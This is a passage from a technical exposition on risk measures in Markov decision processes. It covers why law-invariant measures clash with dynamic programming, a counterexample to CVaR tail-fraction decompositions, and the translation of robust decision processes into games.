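Neither term can be negative, so both are zero. Then a is 0 or 1, and at least one of b and c is zero, so a single measure has all the weight. For example, an even mixture of the worst and best cases assigns 1/2 to each of X, Z and their product, but the rule requires 1/4 for the product.

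The machine with a fixed x then removes the expectation from the list for probabilities drawn once.

### Continuity in place of monotonicity

A second theorem replaces monotonicity with continuity, meaning that a prospect's value changes little if its quantiles change little on average. Under this assumption, only the expectation works when the transition probabilities are redrawn, and no risk measure works when they are drawn once.

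The proof uses the average of n independent copies of X. By additivity and scaling, ρ of this average equals ρ(X) for every n. By the law of large numbers, the average converges to the constant E[X] as n grows. Continuity then gives ρ(X) = E[X].

The essential infimum is not continuous in this sense, so this argument does not apply to it. For example, the average of a thousand coin tosses is almost certainly near 50, but its worst case is still 0.

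### Why the entropic measure no longer survives

Kupper and Schachermayer's theorem allows a whole family of entropic measures, but in the model of Benyamine and colleagues only the two extremes and the midpoint of that family remain. The two results concern different kinds of risk. Kupper and Schachermayer apply the measure to the randomness within a run, and a consistent rule must pass a final payoff backwards without rescaling it. Benyamine and colleagues apply it to uncertainty about the transition probabilities, and their model takes an expectation over next states and discounts the result at each step. If the planner reaches Left with a known probability of 1/2, the prospect X enters the value of the start state at no more than half its size. The other entropic measures are sensitive to scale, so they can give different advice about the smaller prospect.

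A planner who keeps both law invariance and dynamic programming must therefore value the machine with a fixed x at either 1, as if it were sure to break immediately, or 2, as if it could never break. An owner who used the cautious value would sell for any price above 1, which could be as much as 28% below the average return. The planner can make the worst case less severe by excluding extreme values of x in advance. For example, limiting x to between 0.25 and 0.75 raises the cautious value from 1 to 1.143. But the degree of caution then depends on where the planner sets the limits, not on how likely the values within them are.

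The failures also match known results on computational complexity. When the transition probabilities are drawn once, finding the policy with the best average return is NP-hard even with only two candidate models, and percentile optimisation is also NP-hard. When the probabilities are redrawn each period, dynamic programming quickly finds the policy with the best average return.

### Remembering more than the state

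The theorem rules out Bellman equations that assign a single value to each state, but a planner that also tracks other information might still succeed. Researchers have developed this idea mainly for handling randomness within a run when the transition probabilities are known.

For CVaR, the planner only needs to remember the reward collected so far. Once the planner fixes the target z in the optimisation formula, the remaining problem is to minimise the expected shortfall below z, which dynamic programming can solve by tracking how much of z is still missing. However, this amount can take a continuum of values, even in a process with few states.

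A popular alternative is to track a tail fraction, which always lies between 0 and 1. Chow and colleagues proposed this method in 2015, and others later used it in work such as motion planning for automated vehicles. Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023) showed in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* that for CVaR the method can go wrong however finely the planner divides the interval.

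The counterexample uses a tail fraction of 50% and two equally likely starting states. In state 1, the planner chooses between a certain payoff of 0 and a gamble that loses 50 with probability 0.4 and pays 100 with probability 0.6. State 2 always pays 10.

| Choice in state 1 | Possible results | CVaR, 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Sure payoff | 0 or 10, each with probability 0.5 | 0 |
| Gamble | −50 (0.2), 10 (0.5) or 100 (0.3) | −14 |

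The best achievable CVaR is therefore 0, but the method reports 4.

The error comes from the order of moves in an imaginary game. By the dual representation, CVaR is what the planner gets when an opponent reweights the outcomes unfavourably. Let ζ be the weight the opponent puts on state 1. The sure payoff then gives 10 − 10ζ, and the gamble gives the larger of 10 − 60ζ and 90ζ − 50. The planner actually commits first, and the opponent responds with ζ = 1 against the sure payoff or ζ = 0.4 against the gamble. In the method, the opponent commits first, so the planner can take the sure payoff when ζ is small and the gamble when ζ is large. The opponent's best weight is then 0.6, where both choices give 4. No actual policy achieves this value. Worse, because the two choices tie at that weight, the method may recommend the gamble.

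The tail-fraction method does give the right CVaR for a policy fixed in advance, since the planner then has nothing to adjust. Hau and colleagues suspect that this is why the mistake went unnoticed. They also prove that a similar method finds the best policy for VaR. It works because it maximises over the tail fractions, and swapping the order of two maximisations doesn't change the result. The mistake doesn't affect methods that track the accumulated reward.

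### Other ways out

A planner can also improve the policy directly, without the Bellman equations, for example by estimating how small changes in the policy affect the objective and moving in the best direction. This works for any risk measure for which the planner can estimate these effects. But the best policy may depend on the whole history, and a search among stationary policies would then miss it.

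Alternatively, the planner can give up law invariance and nest the measure. With CVaR at 50% in every period, iteration on the machine converges to 8/7, or about 1.143. This is by definition the correct value of the nested measure, but it is slightly wrong as an estimate of the CVaR of the return with x fixed. In this case, nesting replaces x by 0.25, the average over its worst half, in every period.

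### From decision processes to games

In *Reward Objectives for Robust (PO)MDPs*, Latha, Žikelić and colleagues (2026) use law invariance to translate robust decision processes into games and back. They apply a risk measure to the reward of a random run. In each period, an adversary chooses the transition probabilities from a known set, independently for each state and action.

The translation into a game splits each period into two moves, with the agent picking an action and then an opponent picking the transition probabilities. Suppose the opponent can set the machine's survival probability anywhere between 0.2 and 0.8. In the game, the opponent has only two moves, 0.2 and 0.8, and reaches the values in between by randomising, so an even mixture gives 0.5. The same method works for any set of probabilities with finitely many corners.

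Each strategy in the process corresponds to a strategy in the game against which the opponent can produce the same distributions of total reward. A law-invariant measure depends only on these distributions, so the agent can guarantee the same value in both. A rule that gives extra weight to specific states would have to be adapted to the game separately, because the game has states that the process lacks. The reverse construction, from game to process, replaces each of the opponent's turns with a state in which the agent has only a dummy action.

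For some objectives, the translation also rescales the reward because the game takes twice as many steps. A process with discount factor 0.81 becomes a game with discount factor 0.9 and rewards 0.9 times as large. The expectation and CVaR shrink by the same factor. For the entropic measure, β also has to change, as it did with discounting. A β of −0.01 in the game corresponds to −0.009 in the process.

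The equivalence mostly transfers negative results from one side to the other, and does not supply a fast algorithm. Latha and colleagues consider the expectation, CVaR, the entropic measure and mean minus a multiple of the variance. For total or long-run average reward, they show that deciding whether an agent can guarantee a given value in a robust process is at least as hard as solving "simple stochastic games", for which nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm. If the agent sees only partial signals of the state, no algorithm can decide the question in general. With discounted rewards, an algorithm can still approximate the value as closely as desired.

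Law invariance also explains why a single argument covers all four measures. If a process gives a reward of 100 when some event occurs and nothing otherwise, the law of the reward depends only on the event's probability, and so does the value each measure assigns to it. At a tail fraction of 50%, for example, an event with probability 0.8 gives a CVaR of 60. With a suitably chosen reward, none of the four values falls as the event becomes more likely. Deciding whether the agent can reach a certain value is then the same as deciding whether it can make the event likely enough, and complexity theorists had already shown how hard that problem is.
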